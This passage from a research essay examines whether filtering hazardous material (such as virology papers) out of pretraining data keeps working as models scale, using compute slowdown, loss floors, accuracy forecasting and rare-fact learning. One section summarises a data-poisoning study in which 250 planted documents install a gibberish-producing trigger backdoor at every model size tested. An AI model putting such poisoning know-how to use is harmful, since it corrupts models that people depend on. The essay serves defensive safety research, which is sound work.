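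The amount of training needed to relearn the filtered-out subject, relative to pretraining, fell with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiment but rose in that of Maiwald and colleagues.

### How reliable the trend is

Maiwald and colleagues trained each combination of model size and filter only once. Their p-values reflect variation between proteins or datasets, not between training runs, so an unusually good or bad run could have changed the gap at any one size. Chance is much less likely to have produced the whole trend. The gap in loss increased at every step from 8M to 3B, and five gaps in random order would do that only 1 time in 120. How much the gap grew between any two sizes is less certain.

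For each method, Roland and colleagues trained three models at each size up to 800M, but only one at 2B and one at 5B. The trend is therefore least certain at the sizes closest to a frontier model.

Their filtered and unfiltered models also differed in how they processed training batches. When a batch is too large for the hardware, the training program handles it in pieces and adds up the results before adjusting the parameters. The pieces of one batch could come from different subjects for the unfiltered models, but they all came from the same subject for filtered models below 5B parameters. Most of the comparisons were therefore not quite paired runs.

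The researchers tested the effect of this difference in batching at 200M. An unfiltered model with single-subject batches had a compute ratio of 0.76 on retained specialist subjects, compared with 1 for the model with mixed batches, so batching alone could make a model noticeably worse at a rare subject. However, changing the batching for the two add-on methods moved the ratio on the forget domain by no more than 0.01. The difference in batching therefore probably didn't create the trend, although the researchers didn't run the same check on a filtered model. They expect batching to have a larger effect in bigger models.

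The medical experiment has a different weakness. It measures loss, which can exaggerate the effect of token filtering. A token-filtered model may learn that the flagged words almost never come next, and its loss on medical text would then be high even if it had learned some of the underlying facts. More training might strengthen this tendency, which could explain some of the growth in the slowdown, though Rathi and Radford did not test this.

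Document filtering should suffer much less from this problem, because the documents it keeps still contain many medical words for the model to predict. The slowdown from document filtering also grew with scale. The figure of 30, though much smaller than 7,000, is better evidence that filtered models fall further behind in knowledge as they grow.

### How much each filter missed

An experiment can show whether larger models learn the forget domain from residual documents only if its filter leaves some.

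Two of the three experiments removed nearly all of the data they targeted. Roland and colleagues removed whole collections of papers and code, although related web pages probably remained. Maiwald and colleagues filtered proteins using the taxonomic labels in a public database, and their broadest filter also removed about 1.9 million proteins that had no viral label but resembled viral ones. Because recall was close to perfect in these experiments, their gaps could keep growing with scale even if the gap for a less thorough filter had started to shrink.

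Only Rathi and Radford relied on a classifier that made mistakes. On labelled web documents, their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 and their token classifier had 0.89. Although the document classifier scored higher, filtering with it left far more medical text in the training data than token filtering did. The token classifier labelled more than a tenth of the text as medical in 37% of documents. The document filter removed only 18% of documents, so at least 19% of the original documents were above that threshold and stayed in the training data.

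The 1.8B model trained on about 30 times as much text as the 61M model, so it also trained on about 30 times as much of this leftover medical text. It still fell further behind its unfiltered counterpart than the smaller models did. This is the best evidence in the three studies that larger models don't quickly make up for filtering by learning from what the filter missed.

That evidence stops at 1.8B parameters, and the experiments with deliberate labelling errors or some labels withheld used models of at most about 500M. The 3B and 5B results come from filters that left almost nothing to learn from. If imperfect filters begin to lose their effect at a few billion parameters, none of these experiments would have detected it.

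## How far can the gap be extrapolated?

Even if the trend in those three experiments continues to frontier models, with filtered models falling further behind unfiltered ones, a filtered frontier model could still know more about the hazard than a filtered proxy does. The gap can keep widening while filtered models also learn more about the forget domain as they scale.

### A widening gap, and a filtered model that still improves

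Written out in full, the two power laws for loss on forget-domain text are A·C^(−α) for the unfiltered model and B·C^(−β) for the filtered one, with β smaller than α, as Rathi and Radford found. To find the unfiltered run that matches a filtered model, call the unfiltered run's compute U and set the two losses equal:

A·U^(−α) = B·C^(−β).

Solving for U gives

U = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α),

so the compute slowdown is

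C/U = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

If β is between zero and α, both U and the slowdown grow with compute. The slowdown measures how much the filter has held the model back, but U is a better measure of how much the model knows.

In an invented example, β/α is 0.5 and the slowdown at 10²⁰ FLOP is 100.

| Compute of filtered model (FLOP) | Slowdown | Equivalent unfiltered run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100 | 10¹⁸ |
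| 10²³ | about 3,200 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²¹ |

The slowdown and the compute of the equivalent unfiltered run both grow a thousandfold from the first row to the last. If all the runs are compute-optimal, the filtered model goes from matching an unfiltered model of about 90M parameters to matching one of about 2.9B. The filtered model stops improving on the forget domain only if β is zero, in which case the slowdown grows in proportion to compute.

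The forecast depends heavily on β/α. Document filtering caused a roughly 30-fold slowdown at 1.8B parameters. If β/α is 0.5, extrapolating to Grok 4's estimated compute gives a slowdown of about 34,000-fold, and the filtered model matches an unfiltered one with about 11 billion parameters. If β/α is 0.9, the slowdown is only about 120-fold, and the filtered model matches an unfiltered one with about 185 billion parameters. The gap widens in both cases, but a developer would probably feel very differently about releasing the two models.

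Small runs may not measure the ratio β/α precisely enough for extrapolation. If α is 0.05, moving β/α from 0.9 to 0.8 changes β by only 0.005. That changes the filtered model's loss by about 3.5% over the 890-fold range of compute in the medical experiment, but it changes the slowdown at Grok 4's compute by a factor of four.

### What the straight lines assume

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Extending the two lines to the frontier assumes that loss can fall to zero and that neither slope changes. It also assumes that the frontier corpus has the same mix of text as the proxy corpus, and that the filter misses the same share of hazardous documents.

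Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which of several reasonable words an author chose next. The loss that remains is called irreducible. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates it at 1.52 for one collection of training runs, with the rest of the loss falling as C^(−1/6), where C is training compute. By that fit, the irreducible part is about two-thirds of the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP.

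Roland and colleagues left this term out deliberately. They modelled loss at training step s as A(s + s₀)^(−α), which they can invert to find a step for any positive loss, even one below the baseline's final value. The omission matters little when they measure a slowdown, because the baseline reached the losses they look up at some point in its own training. Rathi and Radford also mostly interpolate between neighbouring points. The missing term matters much more when someone extends the lines a millionfold.

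Suppose the power laws in the invented example describe only the loss above a floor of 1.52, with α = 1/6 and β = 1/12. The unfiltered model's total loss is then 3.11 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2.26 at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the filtered model's is 3.85 and 3.11. A researcher with only these four numbers could extrapolate them to 10²⁶ FLOP in several ways.

| Assumption about the floor | Slowdown at 10²⁶ FLOP | Equivalent unfiltered run (FLOP) |
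|---|---|---|
| No floor for either model | 9,500 | 10²² |
| The same floor for both | 100,000 | 10²¹ |
| A higher floor for the filtered model | 6.6 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

If the two models have the same loss floor, the floor cancels when their losses are set equal, and the earlier formulas still hold for the loss above it. Ignoring the floor makes both lines too flat, especially the unfiltered one, because the unfiltered model is closer to the floor. The researcher would then estimate β/α at 0.67 instead of 0.5 and expect the filtered model to match an unfiltered run ten times larger than the one it actually matches.

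The last row assumes that the filtered model's loss levels off 0.95 above the shared floor, approaching that level with exponent 1/6. No amount of compute would then let the model match an unfiltered run larger than about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. All three assumptions fit the four losses exactly, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP their predictions differ by less than 2%. Accurate measurements at several sizes might distinguish the assumptions, but two or three runs probably wouldn't.

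The filtered model may have a higher loss floor. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a model trained on a fixed amount of data can't reach the irreducible loss, even with unlimited compute, but it gets closer as the amount of data grows. A filtered model has little forget-domain text, so the same limit might apply to that subject. But a frontier model trains on a larger corpus, which would usually contain more residual documents, so its floor would be lower than the proxy's. It would be unsafe to rely on the most reassuring row of the table.

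The slopes may change too. If small models improve on a missing subject mainly by learning general language, as Roland and colleagues suggest, a filtered model should eventually run out of general language to learn, and its line should flatten. The straight line would then overstate what a filtered frontier model knows. If larger models learn much more from the documents a filter misses, the straight line would instead understate that knowledge. We can't tell from the small runs alone which effect is larger.

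A further problem is that both text experiments trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains that model size and data always rise together in such runs, so the fit can't separate their effects. A trend from these runs might hold for a larger model with the same ratio but fail for one trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

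### From loss to test scores

A developer who could forecast loss perfectly still wouldn't know what the model can do. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test usually follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against loss or compute. It stays near chance while loss falls a long way, then climbs quickly and levels off near the top.

In 2024, the usual way to forecast accuracy was in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190M to 1.3B parameters and between one and ten times the compute-optimal amount of data. They first predicted each task's loss, meaning the loss on the correct answer, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

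L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where E is the irreducible loss. They then converted loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Here L₀ is the loss at which the curve is steepest, k sets the steepness (and is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls), and a and b set the curve's top and bottom.

The ladder was used to forecast the accuracy of a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of these two runs. On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were on the harder of two sets of school science questions. They missed by about 17% of the true score, mainly because the first step had overestimated the loss.

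This is a good result, but the 13B run used only about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. On some tests the small models were too weak to show where accuracy would level off, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy. They also used the completion form of each test, because models can choose a lettered option only once they reach several billion parameters. A ladder of small models therefore couldn't directly forecast scores on the multiple-choice form of a weapons test.

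Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up across the two steps, and that predicting accuracy directly from compute works better. If Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α.

Krajewski and colleagues tested their single-step formula for predicting accuracy with models of up to 17B parameters on 12 benchmarks, and the average error was 2 points. Bhagia and colleagues had also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, but their average error was over 30 points. The different formula and how far each group extrapolated probably both contributed to this difference, since Krajewski and colleagues forecast runs with at most 6.7 times the compute of those they had fitted.

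Two features of Krajewski and colleagues' method make it hard to use for hazard filters. When fitting the curve, they dropped every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. On a weapons test, this rule could exclude most of a developer's proxy runs. The formula also has accuracy rising to 100% with enough compute. If a developer fitted it to filtered and unfiltered models separately, it would imply that the filter eventually stops working, whatever the data showed. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for tests that contain mistakes. A filtered model might need a lower ceiling as well, but scores near chance provide almost no evidence of where it should be.

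### How often the forecasts fail

Lourie and colleagues are more sceptical. They found predictable improvement on only a minority of tasks, and showed that the relation between loss and accuracy depends on the training data. They compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better, even where their loss was worse. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

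This is a serious problem for compute slowdown, which matches filtered and unfiltered models by loss even though they trained on different data. In Bhagia and colleagues' experiment, the points for each test fell on one curve, but all the models trained on the same mix. A filtered model may have its own curve, and a developer can't find it by testing unfiltered models.

Small changes in the experiment can also change how accuracy relates to loss. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose smoothly as loss fell in one project but went up and down in another. The two projects shared several corpora but differed in details such as the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts reliable, as they did for neural network training.

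However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that several abilities that seem to emerge suddenly follow smooth S-shaped curves, which can be predicted from weaker models. The study used about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Its method describes each model by a few general capabilities and predicts its other abilities from those, so it could help forecast how an unfiltered model would do on a weapons test. It is less suited to a filtered model, because a hazard filter is meant to break the usual link between general capability and hazardous knowledge.

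More recent work looks for a signal in models that can't yet do the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token in expert-written solutions, with extra weight on tokens that are rare or that leave the model uncertain. This roughly halved the error of existing methods when forecasting accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute. The increase in compute from O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B model to Grok 4 is about a thousand times larger than that.

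A model's score also depends on more than pretraining compute. As *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, later training on instructions or human preferences can change the score substantially, and a frontier model usually gets far more of this training than a proxy does.

### Why the difference is harder to predict than either score

A developer forecasts a filter's effect on a test by subtracting the filtered model's curve from the unfiltered model's. Suppose the forecasts are 60% for the unfiltered model and 50% for the filtered one, each with a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 5.7 points. The size of the filter's effect is therefore largely unknown, even though each forecast is fairly accurate.

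Paired runs help if the two forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between the forecasts falls to 2.5 points. But filtering can change where a curve rises, how steep it is and where it levels off, and errors in predicting those changes don't cancel.

The S shape causes a further difficulty, because the difference in scores can grow and then shrink even if the slowdown never changes. In the invented example below, an unfiltered model's accuracy on a four-option test is

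25% + 75% / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 24))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute. Its score is halfway between chance and perfect at 10²⁴ FLOP. A filter with a constant 100-fold slowdown moves the whole curve two powers of ten to the right, and one with a 10,000-fold slowdown moves it four.

| Compute (FLOP) | No filter | 100-fold slowdown | 10,000-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 25.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
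| 10²² | 28.6% | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 62.5% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| 10²⁶ | 96.4% | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 10²⁸ | 99.8% | 96.4% | 62.5% |

The weaker filter lowers the score by 0.2 points at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 34 points at both 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and only 3.4 points at 10²⁸. Someone who tested models only up to 10²⁴ FLOP would see the benefit growing rapidly, with no sign that it would later shrink. A gap in scores that widens across small runs is therefore weak evidence about the gap at the frontier.

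Scores from small runs also can't distinguish the two filters, which differ by less than 0.2 points at 10²² FLOP. But at 10²⁶ FLOP, one filtered model gets most of the questions right, while the other does little better than guessing.

A score slightly above chance also doesn't determine where a curve will rise. The unfiltered model scores 28.6% at 10²² FLOP. A curve half as steep, with its midpoint at 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁴, passes through the same point. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the shallower curve gives 25.8% and the steeper one 25.2%, a difference too small for an 868-question test to detect. But at 10²⁶ FLOP, the shallower curve gives 62.5% and the steeper one 96.4%.

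### Testing the equivalent unfiltered model

A developer can avoid some of this by extrapolating only the slowdown, which can be measured from loss even in models that score at chance. Extending that trend shows roughly how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered frontier model. The developer can then train an unfiltered model with that much compute, or use an existing one, and test it directly instead of guessing where the S-shaped curve rises. In the first example, the filtered model at 10²⁶ FLOP matches an unfiltered run of 10²¹ FLOP, which uses one hundred-thousandth of the compute.

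The size of the equivalent run would still be uncertain, but the developer could test the whole plausible range. Under the three assumptions about the floor, the equivalent run is between 1.5 × 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP, and even the largest is smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B run. If an unfiltered model at the top of the range can't do anything dangerous, it matters less which assumption is right.

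This is a suggestion rather than an established method, and its weakest assumption is that equal loss means equal capability. A filtered frontier model might predict hazardous text no better than an unfiltered 3B model does, but it would reason far better and know far more about neighbouring subjects. It could work out some of what the filter removed, or make better use of the few facts it did learn. The small model's score would then understate what the frontier model can do, and the loss on hazardous text wouldn't show by how much.

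## Do larger models learn rare facts from fewer documents?

If larger models need fewer documents to learn a fact, trends from small filtered models would be a poor guide to how filters will work on a frontier model. Researchers have studied this without filtering, either by counting how often facts appear in ordinary training data or by inserting invented facts a known number of times. Larger models consistently learn more from the same data. It is less clear whether they need fewer documents when the rest of their training data grows too.

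### Accuracy and the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, any document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts as relevant. BLOOM-176B, a public model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were around ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

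Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, because on a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best where there were the fewest relevant documents. The team also removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, which took out about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8B model on the rest. Compared with the model trained on the full corpus, its accuracy was much lower on questions about common facts and only slightly lower on questions about rare ones. The small drop on rare facts is another floor effect, since the full-corpus model also did poorly on them.

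Larger models did better on rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of their size. By extending that line, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Neither estimate is very informative about current models, because both assume a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. A frontier model may now train on a hundred times as many, with more documents about each fact.

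*Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a similar trend with size across five models, from 160M to 6B parameters, trained on the same data. Their accuracy on a quiz benchmark rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The benchmark doesn't separate rare facts from common ones, so the larger models may have gained mostly on the common ones.

Counts of relevant documents also overstate how often a model sees a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests this is one reason models seem to learn more slowly from natural text than in controlled experiments. In its experiment, 360M-parameter models trained on text with invented facts inserted. Their accuracy climbed steeply over the first 300 exposures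 to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000.

### What a model gains and loses after each exposure

A larger model could do better on rare facts because it learns more each time it sees one, forgets more slowly, or has more spare capacity. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested the first two possibilities. They resumed pretraining of partly trained 1B and 7B models with 120 invented passages added, such as an account of a government on Mars. The models saw some passages once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures.

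After each exposure, the team measured how much the model's log probability for the correct completion had risen. The rise was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model for all three groups of passages. It was no larger in models that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in those that had trained on about 170 billion. If both results hold more widely, training a small proxy for longer won't make it learn as much from each document as a large model does.

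The gain then faded. The share that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last exposure:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁),

where R is the share of the gain that remains and a is the rate of forgetting. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

The evidence that larger models forget more slowly is mixed, and it is weaker than the evidence that they gain more from each exposure. Chang and colleagues compared forgetting rates under twelve matching conditions, and the 7B model's rate was lower than the 1B model's in six and higher in six. But in all twelve, their fitted lines imply that the 7B model would take longer to lose the whole gain, by a factor of 2 to 37 in training tokens. In a typical case, the 7B model would lose it after about 240 billion tokens and the 1B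 model after about 45 billion. These figures are extrapolations, because training continued for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. The 7B model also generally had a lower learning rate, which slows forgetting by itself.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many fewer exposures a larger model needs. Models learned to match search queries to web page addresses, using 32 million addresses. A 14B model that saw each training pair twice ranked the right address first for 64.3% of the pairs, while a 0.6B model needed 16 exposures to reach 67.4%. The larger model was about 23 times the size and needed about an eighth as many exposures for similar accuracy. After two exposures, the small model had stored only 0.19 bits per parameter, far below its capacity, so its disadvantage at that point came from learning less per exposure.

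On queries that weren't in the training data, repeating the same training pairs didn't help the small model, but accuracy after two exposures rose with model size, reaching 22.1% at 14B. A proxy trained on each document more often might therefore remember as much as a larger model but be worse at using what it has learned.

### Capacity, and competition for it

A model also needs enough capacity to store a fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity by training models on invented biographies whose information content they could calculate exactly. For example, a birth date chosen at random from 67,200 dates contains about 16 bits. Across many model sizes and kinds of biography, the models could store about two bits per parameter. By that estimate, a 7B model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and all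 English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A specialist subject may take up very little of a large model's capacity. Suppose the subject has 10,000 papers and each adds 10,000 bits of new information. At two bits per parameter, storing all of it would take 50 million parameters. That is most of a 61M-parameter model, less than 1% of a 6.9B model and a negligible part of a two-trillion-parameter model.

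But models reached two bits per parameter only when they saw each fact about 1,000 times. At 100 exposures, capacity fell to one bit. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the amount of useful knowledge models stored fell about 20-fold at 100 exposures but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold by putting a special marker at the start of every useful document, much as a website's name might mark its pages.

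A model can fail to learn facts that would easily fit when other training data competes for its capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues trained 70M-parameter models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. The models recalled almost none of the biographies when these made up 25% of the tokens or less, but accuracy rose steadily above 30%. At 20%, one model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. If each biography contains about 47 bits, as the choices in Allen-Zhu and Li's similar dataset imply, all the biographies together would have filled only about a tenth of the model's capacity.

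With the share of biographies fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero until models reached a threshold size, then jumped above 60%. The threshold was larger when the share of biographies was smaller.

Gu and colleagues explain this by asking where a model gains most from a little more capacity. Suppose its loss on web text is

C + A·M^(−α),

where M is its capacity and C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA·M^(−α−1), which gets smaller as the model grows. Using the unit to store part of a fact lowers the overall loss in proportion to f, the fact's frequency in the training data. When biographies are a small part of the corpus, storing the fact is worthwhile only if f is greater than αA·M^(−α−1). The frequency a fact needs therefore falls as

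f ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

A small model uses its capacity for common patterns in web text because learning them reduces its loss more than learning rare facts does. A large model has already learned the most useful of these patterns, so it can reduce its loss further by storing rarer facts. This theory assumes that the model has trained long enough to make the best possible use of its capacity.

In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the predicted exponent was 1.283 and the measured one was 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a roughly similar relationship in three families of public models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views to roughly estimate how often each fact appears in training data. The slopes differed between families, so the factor of 14 doesn't apply to all models.

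Thresholds like these are a problem for small proxies, because a hazardous fact could be below a proxy's threshold and far above the target's. Gu and colleagues warn that small models' performance on a small subject may indicate little or nothing about how larger models will do. The jumps also appeared in validation loss, so using loss instead of accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less obvious in real subjects, where some facts are easier to learn than others and each may have its own threshold.

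Average loss can also hide differences in how well models learn rare facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained pairs of small models that differed only in the precision of their arithmetic. On web text with invented biographies inserted, the low-precision model had only about 2% higher loss but needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts. These models, with about 40M parameters, rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

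### A near-constant number of documents

The best-known result comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data.

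This seems to contradict the result with biographies, where a model saw each one 3,000 times and learned almost nothing because biographies were too small a share of the training data. Part of the explanation may be that all 250 documents teach the same trigger, which takes very little capacity to store. The 320,000 biographies all had to compete with web text for the model's capacity.

The two results also fit together better than they first appear to. In compute-optimal training, the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size. If the frequency a fact needs falls as 1/M^1.15 and the corpus grows as M, the number of times the fact must appear falls as

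M × 1/M^1.15 = 1/M^0.15.

A model ten times larger would then need about 30% fewer exposures, so the number needed would be nearly constant. Between 600M and 13B parameters, it might fall from 240 to 150. An experiment that tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents could easily miss that drop. Neither team made this inference, which applies a theory of fully trained models to models that saw each fact relatively few times.

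The evidence suggests that a larger model needs far fewer documents to learn a fact if the corpus stays the same, and about the same number or somewhat fewer if the corpus grows in proportion to the model. But when developers enlarge a corpus without changing its mix, the number of documents about each fact grows too, including any that a filter misses. A frontier model could therefore learn many more rare facts than a proxy even if both needed the same number of documents for each.

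The number of documents needed may not stay constant at frontier scale. In a run of 260 billion tokens, 250 documents are on average about a billion tokens apart, but in a run of 40 trillion they would be 160 billion apart. Chang and colleagues fitted lines that imply their 7B model would typically keep about half of its gain from a document after a billion tokens, but less than 5% after 160 billion. They suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are too far apart, however long it trains. But a frontier model might forget more slowly, and they found that larger training batches also slow forgetting. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to corrupted data depends on both the model's size and how far training has progressed.

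Learning a trigger is also very different from learning a technical subject. The trigger phrase has only one meaning in the training data. All 250 documents teach the same response, and any gibberish counts as a correct one. By contrast, 250 papers on a branch of virology may each contain different facts, many of which appear nowhere else. A reader has to connect these facts, and one wrong quantity can make the rest useless. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Their result shows that a larger corpus doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning from a small number of documents, but it gives no reason to think that 250 documents would teach a model a technical skill.

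### From recalling a fact to carrying out a procedure

A model may be able to repeat a sentence from its training data but not answer a question about it, or answer questions about every step of a procedure but not carry it out. Most of the evidence on model size is about the simpler of these abilities.

| What the model has to do | Studies that compare model sizes | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete wording or a pairing from its training data | Chang and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, *Octen-WebGR* | 14M to 14B |
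| Answer a question about a single fact | Kandpal and colleagues, *Neurograf v1* | 125M to 176B |
| Combine several sentences of one passage | Chang and colleagues | 1B and 7B |
| Carry out a procedure that needs many facts | none of these | – |

Chang and colleagues tested three of these abilities in the same models, counting a reworded sentence as a simple question. Each exposure raised the probability of the exact wording most, a paraphrase less, and a conclusion drawn from several sentences least. When the models saw a passage in different words each time, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost disappeared. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities rather than written answers, so it is unclear how many of the facts a model would have written.

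Variety also helps models use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained repeatedly on one statement of a fact with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The first group was worse at applying the fact or combining it with another, though its answers were often approximately right. The number of documents can therefore be misleading, since ten copies of one protocol would probably teach a model less than ten independent descriptions of it.

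Even a model that knows all the relevant facts may not be able to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models were trained for hundreds of passes on a small dataset, until they had memorised all of it. As the title indicates, their ability to combine facts still depended on what they had seen in pretraining.

Of these experiments, the one closest to testing a procedure used a school mathematics exercise. Gu and colleagues trained models on worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, then tested them on new points. Accuracy again stayed low until the model was large enough or the examples were common enough. A single formula is much simpler than a laboratory protocol, but the result suggests that thresholds apply to methods as well as facts.

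A model's ability to carry out a procedure with many steps could improve more abruptly than its knowledge of any one part. Suppose the procedure requires 20 facts, and the model knows each with the same probability, independently of the others. At 80% per fact, it knows all 20 about 1% of the time. This rises to 36% at 95% per fact and 82% at 99%. Steady progress on questions about single facts could therefore precede a sudden improvement in carrying out the procedure, and small models would show only the steady progress.

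The facts in a real procedure aren't independent. A model that learns one step from a paper will often learn the next from the same paper, so this calculation underestimates the chance of learning all 20. A capable model might also infer a missing step from general knowledge of the field, or recognise that something is missing and look it up. Either would let a frontier model carry out a procedure without having learned every fact from its training data. How much this helps probably depends on general ability, where a small proxy differs most from its target.

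## What happens to the documents a filter misses as models grow?

Larger models learn more from the same documents, so a filter that works well on a proxy could work less well on a frontier model. The argument runs as follows:

1. No practical filter has perfect recall, so some hazardous documents stay in the training data.
2. A larger model usually trains on a larger corpus. If recall stays the same, more residual documents get through.
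3. The larger model may also learn more from each of them.
4. The filtered model therefore learns more about the hazard as it grows, and the filter may eventually make little difference.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the end of the last step doesn't follow from the rest. The unfiltered model also trains on more hazardous documents, so the gap between it and the filtered model may widen.

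### How many documents get through

Suppose a corpus of 500 billion tokens contains 10,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 99% recall leaves 100 of them. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens with the same mix of text contains 600,000 hazardous documents, and the same filter leaves 6,000. To leave only 100, it would need a recall of about 99.98%.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers to get the same protection. It bases this on the poisoning experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to teach a trigger phrase to models of every size tested. If 250 documents were also enough to teach a hazardous skill, a filter would need a recall of just over 97.5% to protect a model trained on the smaller corpus and about 99.96% to protect one trained on the larger corpus.

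Unlike the planted documents, hazardous documents may teach different things from one another, so the number of distinct texts that get through the filter matters as well as the total number of documents. The table shows four possibilities for the hazardous part of the larger corpus.

| Hazardous text in the larger corpus | Residual documents | Different texts among them |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 different texts | 6,000 | 6,000 |
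| 60 exact copies of each of 10,000 texts | 6,000 | about 100 |
| 60 different versions of each of 10,000 texts | 6,000 | up to about 4,500 |
| 10,000 texts, once each | 100 | 100 |

A classifier gives identical documents identical scores, so it removes either all 60 copies of a text or none. If the developer deletes exact duplicates before training, the second row becomes the fourth. Edited, quoted or translated versions are harder to handle because the filter may catch some and miss others. If it missed each version with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, about 45% of texts with 60 versions would have at least one get through (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). The true share would probably be lower because versions of the same text resemble each other.

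The last row applies if the smaller corpus already contains every hazardous text, which is plausible for some specialist subjects. A 500-billion-token corpus could include most of the public papers on a narrow branch of virology, and another 29.5 trillion tokens of web text might add little except discussion of those papers. The number of residual documents would then stop growing well before the corpus did.

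It isn't obvious whether 100 texts repeated 60 times each are more dangerous than 6,000 texts that each appear once. In the experiments with invented facts, small models rarely learned a fact from fewer than about ten exposures, so a model might learn the 100 texts well but little of the 6,000. But if the 6,000 texts describe the same few techniques in different words, each technique would appear many times in training, and models learn more from varied descriptions than from copies.

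### A limit on what an imperfect filter can do

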